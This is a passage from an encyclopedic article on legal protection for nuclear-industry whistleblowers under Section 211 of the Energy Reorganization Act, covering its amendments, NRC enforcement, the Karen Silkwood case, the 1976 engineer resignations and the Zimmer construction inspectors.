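# Whistleblowers and employee protection in the nuclear industry

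## Who regulates nuclear workplaces and what the law promises employees

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, a United States law, forbids employers in the nuclear industry from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. Congress enacted it in 1978 and amended it in 1992 and 2005. It covers workers at civilian nuclear plants, the firms that build and service them, most of the government's nuclear weapons sites and, since 2005, the federal agencies responsible for the plants and weapons sites. An employee who loses a job for reporting a violation can ask the Department of Labor to order reinstatement and back pay. The nuclear regulator can also fine the employer. Older documents call the law Section 210, its number until 1992.

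Congress took the wording almost unchanged from the Clean Air Act and the Federal Water Pollution Control Act, whose drafters had borrowed from labour law and a statute on coal miners' health and safety. Congress reasoned that employees and union officials could help make sure that employers obeyed the nuclear safety rules.

### The regulator and the firms it licenses

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both ran the government's nuclear programmes, including military production, and licensed private reactors. Congress abolished it in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* and split up its work. Licensing went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and most of the rest went to an administration that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Five commissioners head the NRC. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong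 to the same party.

According to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the NRC regulates power reactors, research and test reactors, fuel factories, the radioactive materials that hospitals, industry and universities use, the transport and disposal of waste, and the dismantling of old sites. States can take over part of the work of regulating radioactive materials by agreement with the NRC, and Indiana became the forty-first to do so in September 2026.

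A company that holds an NRC licence is called a licensee. At a power plant, this is usually the utility that runs it. But contractors and subcontractors do much of the physical work, such as pouring concrete, welding pipe, laying cable and inspecting the results, and a worker may be two or three firms removed from the licensee. Congress named contractors and subcontractors in the law from the start. A law that bound only licensees would leave out many of the people best placed to see a defect.

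The NRC licenses only a few of the Department of Energy's facilities. The Department owns the weapons sites, such as Hanford in Washington State, and pays contractors to run them.

### Why quality assurance depends on workers who report defects

Because the NRC cannot inspect everything itself, it requires licensees to check their own work through a system of inspections and records called quality assurance. Licensees must apply the criteria in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations to all activities affecting safety-related equipment, as the NRC explains in *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. Under Appendix B, the people who check the work must have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. Auditors must not be directly responsible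 for the area they audit.

This oversight depends on individuals who write down what they saw. Once concrete covers a pipe support, the inspector's signed form may be the only evidence of how a crew installed it. If the form is false, the licensee's managers are unlikely to find out, and the NRC is even less likely to.

The NRC's reporting rules also depend on someone passing information up to management. Under the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the part of the federal regulations that governs reactors, a licensee must tell the agency within two working days of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety. A licensee breaks this duty only if it fails to pass on information that it has identified as significant. If a foreman knows about a defect and tells no one, the two-day period does not begin.

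An inspector who reports a defect takes a risk. The report usually means rework and delay, and the inspector's supervisor may be responsible for the schedule. The employer can dismiss the inspector or retaliate less openly, with a demotion, a transfer, a worse shift or a place on the next list of layoffs. Staying quiet can also be risky, because under the same part of the regulations the NRC may take enforcement action against an employee who knowingly causes a violation, or who deliberately gives the agency information that the employee knows to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. An inspector whose boss wants a signature on a false record therefore risks enforcement action by signing and retaliation by refusing. Section 211 is supposed to prevent the retaliation, or at least to compensate the inspector for it afterwards.

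Retaliation also harms more than the person punished, since one dismissal may deprive the plant of many later reports. In *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, the NRC describes a "chilling effect" in which other workers see what happened and conclude that they are not free to speak.

### The law as Congress wrote it in 1978

The Labor Department's Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) preserves the law's original wording in a line-by-line markup. Under that wording, an employer could not fire an employee, or "discriminate" in pay or conditions, because of certain acts, which lawyers call protected activity. Employers included NRC licensees, applicants for a licence, and the contractors and subcontractors of either. "Discrimination" is still the legal term for this punishment,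 though "retaliation" is plainer.

The 1978 list of protected acts covered employees who started, or were about to start, a proceeding under the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It also covered employees who testified in such a proceeding, or who assisted in one or in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the two acts. Most of these acts are formal dealings with the government. Congress did not mention the most common way of raising a concern, telling a supervisor.

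An employee had thirty days from the punishment to complain to the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary had thirty days from the complaint to investigate and ninety to issue an order. If the employee won, the Secretary had to order the employer to end the violation and reinstate the employee with back pay, and could also award compensatory damages for other losses. If the employee asked, the employer also had to pay the reasonable costs of the case, including lawyers and expert witnesses. Employees who lost had to pay their own costs, which the law's sponsors expected to discourage frivolous claims.

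These remedies are still in force today, and they are meant to repair the harm to the employee. The Secretary's order includes no fine or punitive damages. A court can award punitive ("exemplary") damages only if an employer disobeys an order and the Secretary sues to enforce it.

Congress also excluded from protection any employee who deliberately causes a violation of nuclear safety requirements while "acting without direction from his or her employer", and that exclusion is still in force. A technician who falsifies a test record on his own initiative and then reports the falsification has no claim under Section 211, but a technician who did so on a manager's orders may have one. If the exclusion also covered employees who acted on orders, an employer could silence people by involving them in the violation.

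### The amendments of 1992 and 2005

The table sets out the main changes. A blank cell means that Congress left the point alone.

| | 1978 | Added or changed in 1992 | Added or changed in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Starting, testifying in or assisting a proceeding, or other action to carry out the acts | Reporting a violation to the employer; refusing unlawful work; testifying before Congress | |
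| Employers named | NRC licensees, applicants, their contractors and subcontractors | Licensees of states that have agreements with the NRC; most Energy Department contractors | The NRC, its contractors and the Energy Department |
| Time to complain | 30 days | 180 days | |
| What the employee must prove | Left to the courts: protected activity was a motivating factor | Protected activity was a contributing factor | |
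| Employer's defence | Left to the courts: it would probably have done the same anyway | The same defence, by "clear and convincing evidence" | |
| Relief before the final order | None | Reinstatement and back pay, once a judge recommends them | |
| Route to a trial court | None for the complaint itself | | Federal district court, after a year without a final decision |

President George H. W. Bush signed the amendments on 24 October 1992, and they applied to complaints filed on or after that day. The act contained two sections numbered 210, so Congress also used the amendments to renumber the second.

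Adding internal reports to the law's text settled a dispute over whether they were protected. The Secretary of Labor and several federal appeals courts had already treated a report to one's own employer as protected activity, but one appeals court had ruled that it was not. The new clause on refusing unlawful work has a condition that a worker could easily miss. The employee must have told the employer what was illegal about the task, so a welder who switches to other work without saying so does not meet it.

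Congress extended the law to Energy Department contractors partly in response to a court ruling. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed the case of a former contractor employee who had reported safety violations at Hanford, ruling that Congress had chosen not to cover the Department's private contractors. Representative Ron Wyden cited the ruling in support of the extension. According to a press report from the time, cited by the Office of Administrative Law Judges, tens of thousands of weapons workers gained protection. The extension left out contractors in the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and the law still does not cover them.

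Many cases depend on the new burden of proof, because employers seldom say they are dismissing someone for reporting a defect and instead cite lateness, a quarrel or a reorganisation. Before 1992 the Secretary borrowed the test for such mixed motives from *Mt. Healthy*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a schoolteacher who lost his post after publicly criticising a school policy. Under that test the employee had to show that protected activity was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The employer could still win by showing, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that it would have made the same decision anyway.

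Suppose an inspector with a poor attendance record reports a batch of bad welds, and the contractor fires her a week later. Under the old test, the contractor would win if it persuaded the judge that it would more likely than not have fired her for attendance alone. Since 1992, she has only had to show that the report was a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in her dismissal. The contractor then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A judge who finds the two explanations about equally plausible, or the contractor's slightly more plausible, should decide for the inspector.

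An employer that meets the higher standard still escapes liability completely. Congress had gone further in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under that act, an employer that lets a forbidden motive such as race or sex influence a decision breaks the law even if it would have made the same decision without it, and may owe the worker's legal fees. The Office of Administrative Law Judges described the nuclear amendment as a middle ground between that rule and the old one.

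The 1992 amendments made it easier for employees to win a case once it was under way, but they also made it harder for some to get a complaint investigated. The Secretary must now dismiss a complaint without investigating it unless the employee first makes a prima facie showing, which means putting forward enough to support the claim that protected activity contributed to the punishment, before anyone has responded to it. Even then, the Secretary may not investigate if the employer can already prove its defence to the higher standard. Representative Ford told the House that the aim was to reduce frivolous claims. These conditions could also hurt an honest employee whose best evidence is in the employer's files.

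Since 1992 the Secretary has had to order reinstatement and back pay as soon as a judge recommends them after a hearing, while damages wait for the final order. When Ford defended early reinstatement, he had in mind a constituent, Carolyn Larry, who had filed a complaint against Detroit Edison and waited nearly five years between a judge's decision in her favour and the Secretary's order. Congress also required employers to post the law in the workplace, and made clear that Section 211 takes away no other right an employee may have under federal or state law, so an employee can also bring a state-law claim for wrongful dismissal.

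The 2005 changes, reproduced in the Department of Labor's *Excerpts from Conference Report 109-190*, were part of a large energy bill. Staff of the NRC and the Energy Department gained the same protection as the people they oversee. The other main change lets an employee take a case to a federal district court, where a judge considers it afresh, if the Secretary has issued no final decision within a year and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith. Congress had used the same approach in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law on corporate fraud.

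A less noticed section of the same bill bars the Energy Department from reimbursing a contractor's legal costs in a whistleblower case once the contractor has lost on the merits before a Labor Department judge, unless the contractor wins on appeal. The ban applies only to contracts signed after August 2005. Where reimbursement was available, a weapons contractor could appeal at public expense while the worker paid for a lawyer privately.

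### Who compensates, who punishes and who examines the defect

When a worker reports a defect and then loses a job, as the inspector who reported the bad welds did, different bodies decide three separate matters.

The Department of Labor handles the employee's claim for her job and lost pay. Only the department can order the contractor to take her back or compensate her, and she must file a complaint with it within 180 days of the punishment. Writing to the NRC does not count as filing, and an NRC investigation does not extend the deadline. The two agencies keep each other informed. The Secretary of Labor must notify the NRC of each complaint, and a memorandum of understanding sets out each agency's duties.

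The NRC is responsible for punishing the contractor under its own rule, 10 CFR 50.7, which takes its list of protected activity from Section 211. The NRC may deny, suspend or revoke a licence, impose a civil penalty (a fine), or take other enforcement action. None of the money from a fine goes to the inspector. Matching rules cover other activities, including fuel production, waste disposal and spent fuel storage. When warranted, the agency also acts against the manager responsible. The rules were long ambiguous about whether the NRC could fine a contractor that held no licence, and the NRC (2007) amended them to make clear that it could.

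Section 50.7 also says that protected activity does not make an employee immune from discipline for legitimate reasons. Most employers' defences start from this provision. The section also forbids any employment agreement or settlement that would discourage an employee from taking information to the NRC.

The NRC treats the inspector's report about the welds as an allegation, meaning an unverified claim that something in a regulated activity is improper or inadequate, and must examine it on its technical merits. In 1992 Congress separated this review from the employment dispute. The NRC and the Energy Department may not delay action on an alleged substantial safety hazard because the employee has also filed a retaliation complaint, and they may not consider a finding that no retaliation occurred when deciding whether the hazard exists.

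Because the files are separate, their outcomes can differ. The inspector can win her job back even if she was wrong about the welds, since the NRC wants employees to feel free to raise concerns "regardless of the merits of the concern". Being right about them may not save her job if the contractor had planned the layoff months before. The NRC may fine a company over its treatment of an employee who never complained to the Labor Department, or take no action over one who won there. Anyone using official records to judge how well the law works has to know which of these files each number comes from.

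Section 211 and 50.7 prohibit retaliation, but neither requires an employer to create what the NRC calls a safety-conscious work environment, where people readily raise concerns. The agency stated this expectation in a May 1996 policy statement, which is not a regulation. In 1999 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, petitioned for a rule requiring licensees to train supervisors in their duties towards employees who raise concerns. An NRC task group considered the petition along with wider questions about how the agency handled retaliation. In March 2003 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to pursue a rule on oversight of the safety-conscious work environment and told the staff to write guidance on good practice instead.

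The NRC is revising its regulations under a May 2025 executive order that requires a wholesale review and rewrite, with an emphasis on faster licensing. As of June 2026, the employee protection rule, Section 50.7, had not changed and did not carry the January 2027 expiry date that the NRC has attached to at least one neighbouring section. The new licensing framework in the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53* has its own employee protection section. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the first major reactor rule to become final under the order concerns the use of test data from government demonstration reactors.

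Quality assurance may change more under *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule in which the NRC would let applicants who meet certain conditions use a streamlined alternative to Appendix B. It would check each component according to its importance for safety and would end NRC oversight of some suppliers "when appropriate". If the agency adopts this, the willingness of those suppliers' employees to report defects will matter more. Section 211 is an act of Congress, so the NRC cannot amend it.

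### The problem of inference

Whether the law brought safety concerns to light is a separate question from whether it protected the people who raised them. An inspector's report may lead to the repair of a dangerous defect and also end her career. Another inspector may win a large award over a concern that turned out to be trivial. Evidence that settles one question may be useless for the other, and the evidence on both is incomplete.

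The most serious gap in the records is workers who stay silent. An inspector who notices a bad weld but signs the form because he is worried about losing his income leaves no trace in any file. If Section 211 works as Congress hoped, it mainly encourages people like him to speak up, and most of them never need to use the law because a supervisor thanks them and somebody fixes the weld. If the law fails, it mainly fails people who stay silent, and they don't appear in any record either. Surveys that ask workers whether they would raise a concern capture these effects better than case files do, although workers may act differently in front of an angry manager than they say they would.

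Famous cases are good evidence of what can happen when a nuclear worker raises a concern, and sometimes of how it happens, but they are no basis for estimating how often. They became famous because something in them was extreme, such as a death, a plant shutdown or a hearing in Congress, and there is no reason to think they resemble the typical case. The distortion can run in either direction, since newspapers miss both the worker who let the filing deadline pass and the one whose manager listened.

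Official counts of allegations are hard to interpret. If workers at one plant send the NRC forty allegations in one year and eighty in the next, the plant may have become more dangerous, or its managers may have begun to punish people who use the internal channels, so that workers go outside. The increase could also be good news, if a new resident inspector has earned the workforce's trust. A fall from eighty to forty is just as ambiguous, because workers may report less when they are frightened or when they are contented. Distinguishing between these explanations requires independent evidence, such as a survey, an inspection, or a defect discovered another way.

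Changes in the law also make complaint counts hard to compare over time. In 1992 Congress gave employees six times as long to file, widened the list of protected acts and extended coverage to weapons contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of complaints to the Labor Department even if employers behaved as before. The new prima facie requirement tended to reduce at least the number of investigations. Success rates before and after 1992 are also hard to compare because the burden of proof changed. When employer and employee settle, the case usually ends without a finding on whether retaliation took place. If employers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, the cases that reach a judge will make employees' complaints look weaker than they were overall.

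That leaves comparisons, the most obvious of which is between the years before and after 1978. This one is hard to interpret because the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania came in March 1979, only a few months after the law, and changed both the regulator and the industry. A difference between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s could come from the accident as easily as from the statute.

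Comparing sectors avoids some of these problems. From 1978 to 1992, federal law protected employees of NRC licensees and their contractors but, according to the 1991 ruling, not employees of the Energy Department's contractors, although many did similar work with similar materials. Weapons sites also differed in other ways, especially in their secrecy, so a worse record there is only suggestive evidence of the law's effect. Researchers can also compare the same sites before and after the 1992 amendment brought them under the law. They can make a further comparison with countries that have nuclear industries but weaker protection, such as Japan, though employment customs differ there as well as statutes.

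The remaining comparison is with American plants where the law applied in full and employees still stayed silent. When many employees could see a serious problem and none of them reported it to the regulator, that is direct evidence that legal protection is not enough to make people speak. It is weaker evidence against the law than it first appears, because nobody knows how many more such plants there would have been without it. It would be useful to know whether the employees feared punishment, doubted that anyone would act, or did not recognise the problem. Section 211 addresses only the first of these reasons.

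## Cases from before the law: Karen Silkwood and the General Electric engineers

Nuclear workers took safety concerns outside their companies before Congress passed the law in 1978. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, raised concerns through her union. She died in November 1974 on her way to meet a reporter. Early in 1976, three engineers at General Electric (GE) and one at the NRC resigned and made their concerns public.

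### What the union alleged at the Cimarron plant

Silkwood, who was 28, worked at Kerr-McGee's Cimarron plant near Crescent. The plant made plutonium fuel rods for the Fast Flux Test Facility, a government test reactor being built at Hanford. It also made uranium pellets for a maker of commercial reactor fuel. On 27 September 1974 she and other representatives of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union met officials of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated the plant, and complained about working conditions. The union also believed that staff were falsifying quality-control records for the fuel rods, and Silkwood began collecting evidence.

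AEC inspectors started work on the complaints about working conditions on 21 November, eight weeks after the meeting and eight days after her death. They divided the complaints into 39 allegations. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reviewed the case in 1975 and reported that the inspectors had found at least some substance in 20 of these, of which only three were violations. Laboratory staff had used plutonium in metal form, which the licence did not allow. On two occasions the log for a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves, showed more plutonium than the safe limit. The company had also failed to report a spill within 24 hours, even though the spill took 40 hours to clean up. The other 17 allegations described conditions that broke no specific safety requirement. According to Time's *The Silkwood Mystery*, the result pleased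 Kerr-McGee and left the union "not satisfied".

A quality-control analyst admitted touching up photographic negatives of fuel-rod test welds with a felt-tip pen. He said the marks he hid came from the darkroom, not from flaws in the welds, and that he wanted to keep his supervisor from rejecting the pictures and making him redo the whole sample. Three other analysts believed that a colleague knew the acceptable range for fuel pellets before he tested them, which would defeat the purpose of an independent test. That colleague did an estimated 75 to 83 per cent of the analyses and earned far more overtime than the others. He denied having access to the figures but acknowledged that a supervisor had once given him the answer.

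A government task force then reviewed the fuel and concluded that the rods met the required quality and that the union's quality-control allegations were unsubstantiated. It also recommended stronger contract requirements for documentation, data analysis and internal audits. The rods may well have been sound, but the analyst had still altered a record that others relied on to judge them.

The task force was not fully independent. One member was the quality control manager at the Hanford laboratory responsible for the reactor, and another worked for a Westinghouse division with a large part in the project. The day after the AEC set up the task force, Kerr-McGee told Hanford that it wanted no more government contracts unless it was charged or cleared. Only one other company was making this fuel, and Kerr-McGee's price was about a fifth lower. The members told GAO they knew of the company's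 position but it had not influenced them.

The plant also could not account for all of its plutonium. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court put the shortfall for 1972 to 1976 at 4.4 kilograms, after allowing for material left in the equipment. That was 0.522 per cent of the plutonium the plant had received, slightly over the permitted 0.5 per cent. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corporation* (1985), the federal appeals court for the 10th Circuit, in Denver, cited evidence that as much as 10.4 kilograms was missing. The higher figure may include what was left in the equipment. Measurement errors as well as theft can produce such a gap, and an internal NRC memo concluded that nobody had diverted a significant quantity.

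### The contamination and the crash

*The Karen Silkwood Story* (Los Alamos Science, 1995), an account from the government laboratory that later tested her, describes three consecutive days in November 1974 when Silkwood was found to have plutonium on her. On the evening of 5 November, a monitor detected it while she was polishing plutonium samples in a glovebox. Her gloves had plutonium on the surfaces that touched her hands, but technicians found no leaks in them and no significant plutonium in the air. The next morning, the monitor detected plutonium on her again after an hour of paperwork. On 7 November, she already had plutonium on her when she arrived for work.

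A company team went home with her that day and found plutonium in the bathroom, kitchen and bedroom, with the highest reading on a package of bologna and cheese in the refrigerator. Four urine samples she had collected at home were highly radioactive, while those she gave at the plant or Los Alamos contained very little plutonium or none. The AEC identified no more than 0.0003 grams of plutonium in the apartment and on the people affected, and Silkwood's body contained less than half the amount then permitted for plutonium workers.

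Kerr-McGee accepted in court that the plutonium that contaminated Silkwood came from its plant, and both sides accepted that someone had added plutonium to her urine samples. The AEC concluded that the contamination probably did not come from an accident in the plant. Nobody has established who was responsible.

Kerr-McGee alleged that Silkwood had taken the plutonium herself to embarrass the company, and Time thought the AEC's findings supported this. An NRC employee compiled a list of events that could support this view. Workers had voted only 88 to 61 in October to keep the union, negotiations on a new contract began on 6 November, and the union had not raised any of its allegations at the plant's monthly safety meetings. Silkwood explained that she had spilled some urine in the bathroom on the morning of 7 November and had put the bologna on the toilet seat. That might explain how plutonium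 spread around the apartment, but not how it got into the samples. A jury later expressly rejected Kerr-McGee's theory, without deciding how the plutonium had reached her home. Others speculated that someone had contaminated her deliberately, but her family's lawyers did not make that claim at the trial.

On 13 November Silkwood left a union meeting in Crescent at about seven in the evening to meet a *New York Times* reporter and a union official. About an hour later the highway patrol learned of a crash seven miles south of the town, and she was dead at the scene. A state trooper concluded that she had fallen asleep at the wheel. The autopsy found methaqualone, a sedative, at almost twice the dose recommended for inducing drowsiness. The union alleged that another vehicle had struck her car and pushed it off the road. The Supreme Court and the appeals court both described the crash as an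 unrelated accident, but the lawsuit was about the contamination, so the jury did not have to decide what caused her death.

The union said Silkwood was carrying evidence of safety hazards and falsified records. AEC inspectors checked the car for radiation that night, with a Kerr-McGee representative and a trooper present, and one of them remembered seeing papers but could not describe their contents. Her boyfriend received the car and its contents, with her parents' permission. The contents included some papers on health and safety at the plant, but the union maintained that others had disappeared. GAO left the question of missing papers to the FBI, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Firm to Settle Silkwood Case* (1986), reported that the documents she meant to hand over were never found.

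### The lawsuit over the contamination

Silkwood's father, Bill Silkwood, sued Kerr-McGee on behalf of her estate under Oklahoma's ordinary law of personal injury and property damage. He argued that the company had let plutonium escape and that the plutonium had harmed his daughter and her belongings. Because the suit was about contamination rather than retaliation, the jury did not have to decide whether Kerr-McGee had punished her for complaining.

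The witnesses disagreed about the plant. Karl Morgan, who had directed radiation protection at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory for 29 years, called it one of the worst operations he had ever reviewed. An NRC official testified that no staff had been seriously exposed, but that he did not think the company was keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable, as the rules required. In May 1979 the jury awarded $500,000 for personal injury, $5,000 for property and $10 million in punitive damages.

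The appeals court voted 2–1 to leave only the $5,000 in place, UPI reported in *Federal appellate court overturns Silkwood judgment* (1981). It found too little evidence that anyone had intentionally contaminated Silkwood. It also ruled that Oklahoma's workers' compensation scheme was the only remedy for her injuries, and that federal control of nuclear safety prevented a state from imposing punitive damages.

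In January 1984 the Supreme Court reversed the second ruling by five votes to four. Justice White reasoned that Congress had given the NRC sole authority to set safety standards but had always assumed that injured people could sue under state law. When Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents in 1957, its committee reports described state law as the source of victims' rights. State law traditionally included punitive damages, so Kerr-McGee had to show that Congress meant to exclude them, and it could not. White admitted that federal safety regulation and state damages awards were in tension, but thought Congress had chosen to "tolerate whatever tension there was".

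Justice Powell objected in dissent that the decision let untrained juries judge the safety of plants that an expert agency already supervised. He noted that the AEC had cited Cimarron about 75 times for minor violations but had never considered one serious enough for a fine. Silkwood's supporters could read the same record as evidence of a lenient regulator. White answered that a company could comply with federal rules and still owe damages. People harmed by a nuclear plant could therefore seek compensation regardless of the regulator's view of the plant.

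The estate never collected the $10 million in punitive damages. In 1985 the appeals court found enough evidence of gross negligence for a jury to consider, but it ordered a new trial on punitive damages because the first jury could have based its award on Silkwood's personal injuries, for which workers' compensation was the only remedy. Kerr-McGee settled in August 1986 for $1.38 million without admitting wrongdoing. About $500,000 went to Silkwood's three children, $70,000 went to her father for expenses, and the lawyers received the rest.

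### The co-workers who complained of harassment

The dispute at Cimarron that most resembles a later Section 211 case concerned Silkwood's co-workers. On 21 January 1975 the union wrote to the NRC accusing Kerr-McGee of a campaign against employees who had complained. It said the company had asked workers to take lie-detector tests to find out who was cooperating with the union and the regulator. The union said Kerr-McGee then moved several of them to an isolated warehouse that held no nuclear material, where a supervisor had to stay with them at all times. After that, according to the union, the company dismissed a former union committeeman and sent the chairman of the local branch to the dirtiest workplace on the site.

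Federal rules already prohibited some forms of retaliation. An NRC regulation barred licensees from dismissing or discriminating against a worker for filing a complaint about radiological working conditions, though it did not clearly protect someone who reported a doctored weld photograph. The National Labor Relations Act protected union activity. But the NRC passed the harassment complaint to the FBI in February, and the National Labor Relations Board began an inquiry, then stopped to avoid jeopardising an FBI investigation that was still only under consideration when GAO reported.

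The dismissed committeeman had formal rights, but nobody was deciding his case. The 1978 law made the Secretary of Labor responsible for cases like his.

### Four engineers resign in the winter of 1976

Robert Pollard, the NRC engineer coordinating the licensing review of the third reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, resigned on 13 January 1976. According to an NRC press release (1976), the agency's chairman, William Anders, first heard of the resignation while filming an interview with Mike Wallace of CBS, a few minutes after Pollard had handed his supervisor the letter. The IEEE CSIT Newsletter's *News, notes, & comment* (1976) quoted Pollard as saying he could not "in conscience remain silent". He called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, chairman of Consolidated Edison, the utility that built them, replied in Time's *Weighing the Evidence*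 that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public.

Pollard's complaint was partly about the NRC itself. His *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (1976) is dated three weeks after he resigned. It begins with the agency's minimum requirements for sealing off the pipes that pass through a reactor's containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. He also charged that NRC managers disregarded the views of individual staff. Anders ordered an inquiry into both matters within a week, but one of the two officials he chose to run it headed the office where Pollard had worked.

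On 2 February, three middle managers in GE's nuclear division, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, also resigned. They belonged to a California group called the Creative Initiative Foundation, and another member helped them plan the announcement for the greatest effect. They then told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the accumulated weaknesses in the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants would eventually cause a serious accident.

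The engineers' most specific concern was the Mark I, GE's containment for its early boiling-water reactors. If a pipe breaks, the Mark I directs the escaping steam into a ring-shaped chamber half full of water, where it condenses, so the containment can be smaller than one that has to hold all the steam. In 1975, tests for a later GE design showed that air and steam rushing into the water would put forces on the chamber that the Mark I's designers had not accounted for. Bridenbaugh, who managed GE's review of the problem, thought that some plants should shut down until the analysis was complete.

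The NRC (1976) disagreed, writing to Representative Benjamin Gilman that Pollard's technical points were "not new" and that a special task group had found that each had received adequate consideration. It said the three GE engineers' concerns were also "being given adequate consideration in the regulatory process". The agency sent the issues to its outside advisers, and a working group of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1976) discussed the testimony of all four men at a public meeting on 25 March.

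Later engineering work showed that the defect was real. The plants kept running while their owners and the NRC studied the forces, and the owners then strengthened the chambers and their supports. But GE and the NRC had known about the problem before anyone resigned. The engineers told Congress and the public about it and disputed the decision to keep the plants running until they were repaired. It is hard to say whether they made the repairs happen sooner.

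The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima in 2011 also had Mark I containments, and many people then saw the engineers' warning as prophetic. The warning only partly fits the accident, because Bridenbaugh was worried about the forces from a sudden pipe break, while the Fukushima reactors overheated after a long loss of power and cooling. The accident did expose a related weakness, which is that a small containment has less room for steam and gas as pressure builds. The NRC afterwards ordered American plants of this type to install more reliable vents.

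### Whom the 1978 law would have helped

In all these cases the concerns became public without a whistleblower statute, and publicity seems to have sped up the official response. The AEC took eight weeks to begin examining the union's complaints about Cimarron, while the NRC opened its inquiry into Pollard's claims within a week of a television interview. Few workers had these options, though. Silkwood had a union with a national office and contacts in the press. The engineers could draw attention by resigning because they held responsible posts, and they soon found other work as consultants to state governments and foreign agencies. A pipefitter who resigned over a bad weld would probably have attracted no press attention and might have struggled to find another job in the industry. The resignations also meant that the organisations that had to fix the problems lost four people who understood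 them.

The 1978 law would have done little for the best-known people in these cases. GE had not punished its three engineers, so the Secretary of Labor would have had nothing to remedy. Pollard worked for the NRC, whose staff the law did not protect until 2005. Silkwood still had her job when she died. The law fits the case of the former committeeman at Cimarron much better.

Congress knew about these events. GAO examined the Silkwood investigations at Senator Lee Metcalf's request, and the Joint Committee heard from the engineers directly. But the employee protection passage in the U.S. Senate (1978) committee report does not mention these events, and neither does the U.S. Congress (1978) conference report, which records only that the House had no such provision and accepted the Senate's. The clause became law on 6 November 1978, six months before the Silkwood jury reached its verdict,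 as part of *Public Law 95-601* (1978), which authorised the NRC's budget.

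## Inspectors who reported defects at reactor construction sites

When the 1978 law took effect, American utilities were building dozens of reactors, and some of the first employees to rely on it were quality-control inspectors on construction sites. By the early 1980s several of these projects were in serious trouble, and Congress told the NRC to find out why. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (1984), by NRC staff members Altman, Ankrum and Brach, put most of the blame on utility managers, some of whom had never built a nuclear plant. It also blamed the NRC for reacting slowly. At Zimmer in Ohio and Comanche Peak in Texas, people had reported defects well before the NRC acted.

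### How an inspector's report stops work

Quality control is the part of quality assurance that deals with the physical work. An inspector checks that a weld has the right size and shape, that the welder was qualified for steel of that thickness and, for important joints, that an X-ray shows no hidden flaw. The inspector also checks where the steel came from. Under *Appendix B to Part 50*, the builder must be able to identify important parts by a heat number, which marks the batch of molten metal they came from, or by a similar label. Pipes made of different steels can look identical, so without such a label nobody can tell by eye whether a crew has installed the right one.

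An inspector who finds a defect writes a nonconformance report. According to a 1984 appeals court judgment, the routine at Comanche Peak was to hang a tag on the item to stop further work, get a number for the report, write down the defect and its location, and send the draft to a supervisor for approval. Koester (1984) enclosed a copy of the judgment with *Enforcement Action 84-87*, a Kansas utility's letter to the NRC.

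Inspection comes after one crew has finished and before the next can start, so a delay caused by a bad weld can look like the inspector's fault. At Zimmer, Comanche Peak and South Texas, the inspectors worked for the contractor whose crews they were checking. Altman and colleagues wrote that utilities were slow to notice bad work partly because of cost and schedule pressure, too few inspectors, and layers of middle managers who filtered out bad news.

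The NRC was poorly placed to make up for this. GAO's *Quality Assurance in the Construction of Nuclear Powerplants* (1981) cites the office's 1978 finding that NRC inspectors did little testing of their own, relied heavily on the utilities' self-evaluations and did not routinely talk to the people doing the work. The NRC was also slower to act on defects at construction sites than at operating plants, because a reactor without fuel poses no immediate danger.

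### Zimmer

The Zimmer affair began with allegations from Thomas Applegate, a private detective rather than an inspector. Cincinnati Gas & Electric, the utility building the plant, had hired him to investigate time-card fraud. In 1980 he told the NRC about theft, widespread drunkenness and workers who made belt buckles from nuclear-grade steel. He also alleged that a fifth of the prefabricated piping had faulty welds, and that someone was retaliating against the radiographers whose X-rays exposed them.

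The NRC's regional office investigated Applegate's claims and rejected most of them. Its investigator later defended the result to James Keppler, the head of the office, writing that "not substantiated" did not mean untrue and that the NRC could not cite a licensee without an objective basis. That was a fair account of the rules, but it let the utility keep building as if Applegate had been wrong.

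Applegate then went to the Government Accountability Project (GAP), a Washington group that represents whistleblowers. GAP complained to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal body that handles disclosures of wrongdoing in government, whose staff sent the complaint to the NRC's chairman. The NRC's internal auditors concluded in August 1981 that the first investigation had been unsatisfactory. After Applegate and GAP's lawyers complained about the auditors, the chairman ordered another NRC inquiry into whether the auditors had made a good-faith effort.

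A second investigation of the plant had begun in January 1981, when NRC staff went to the site to check four allegations from a former quality-control inspector, including one about an unjustified firing. The investigation soon expanded to cover allegations from other employees and from GAP. Keppler later told Applegate that the NRC team had not planned to interview him because it thought GAP had already passed on all his information. The team interviewed him only after GAP's lawyer said there was more.

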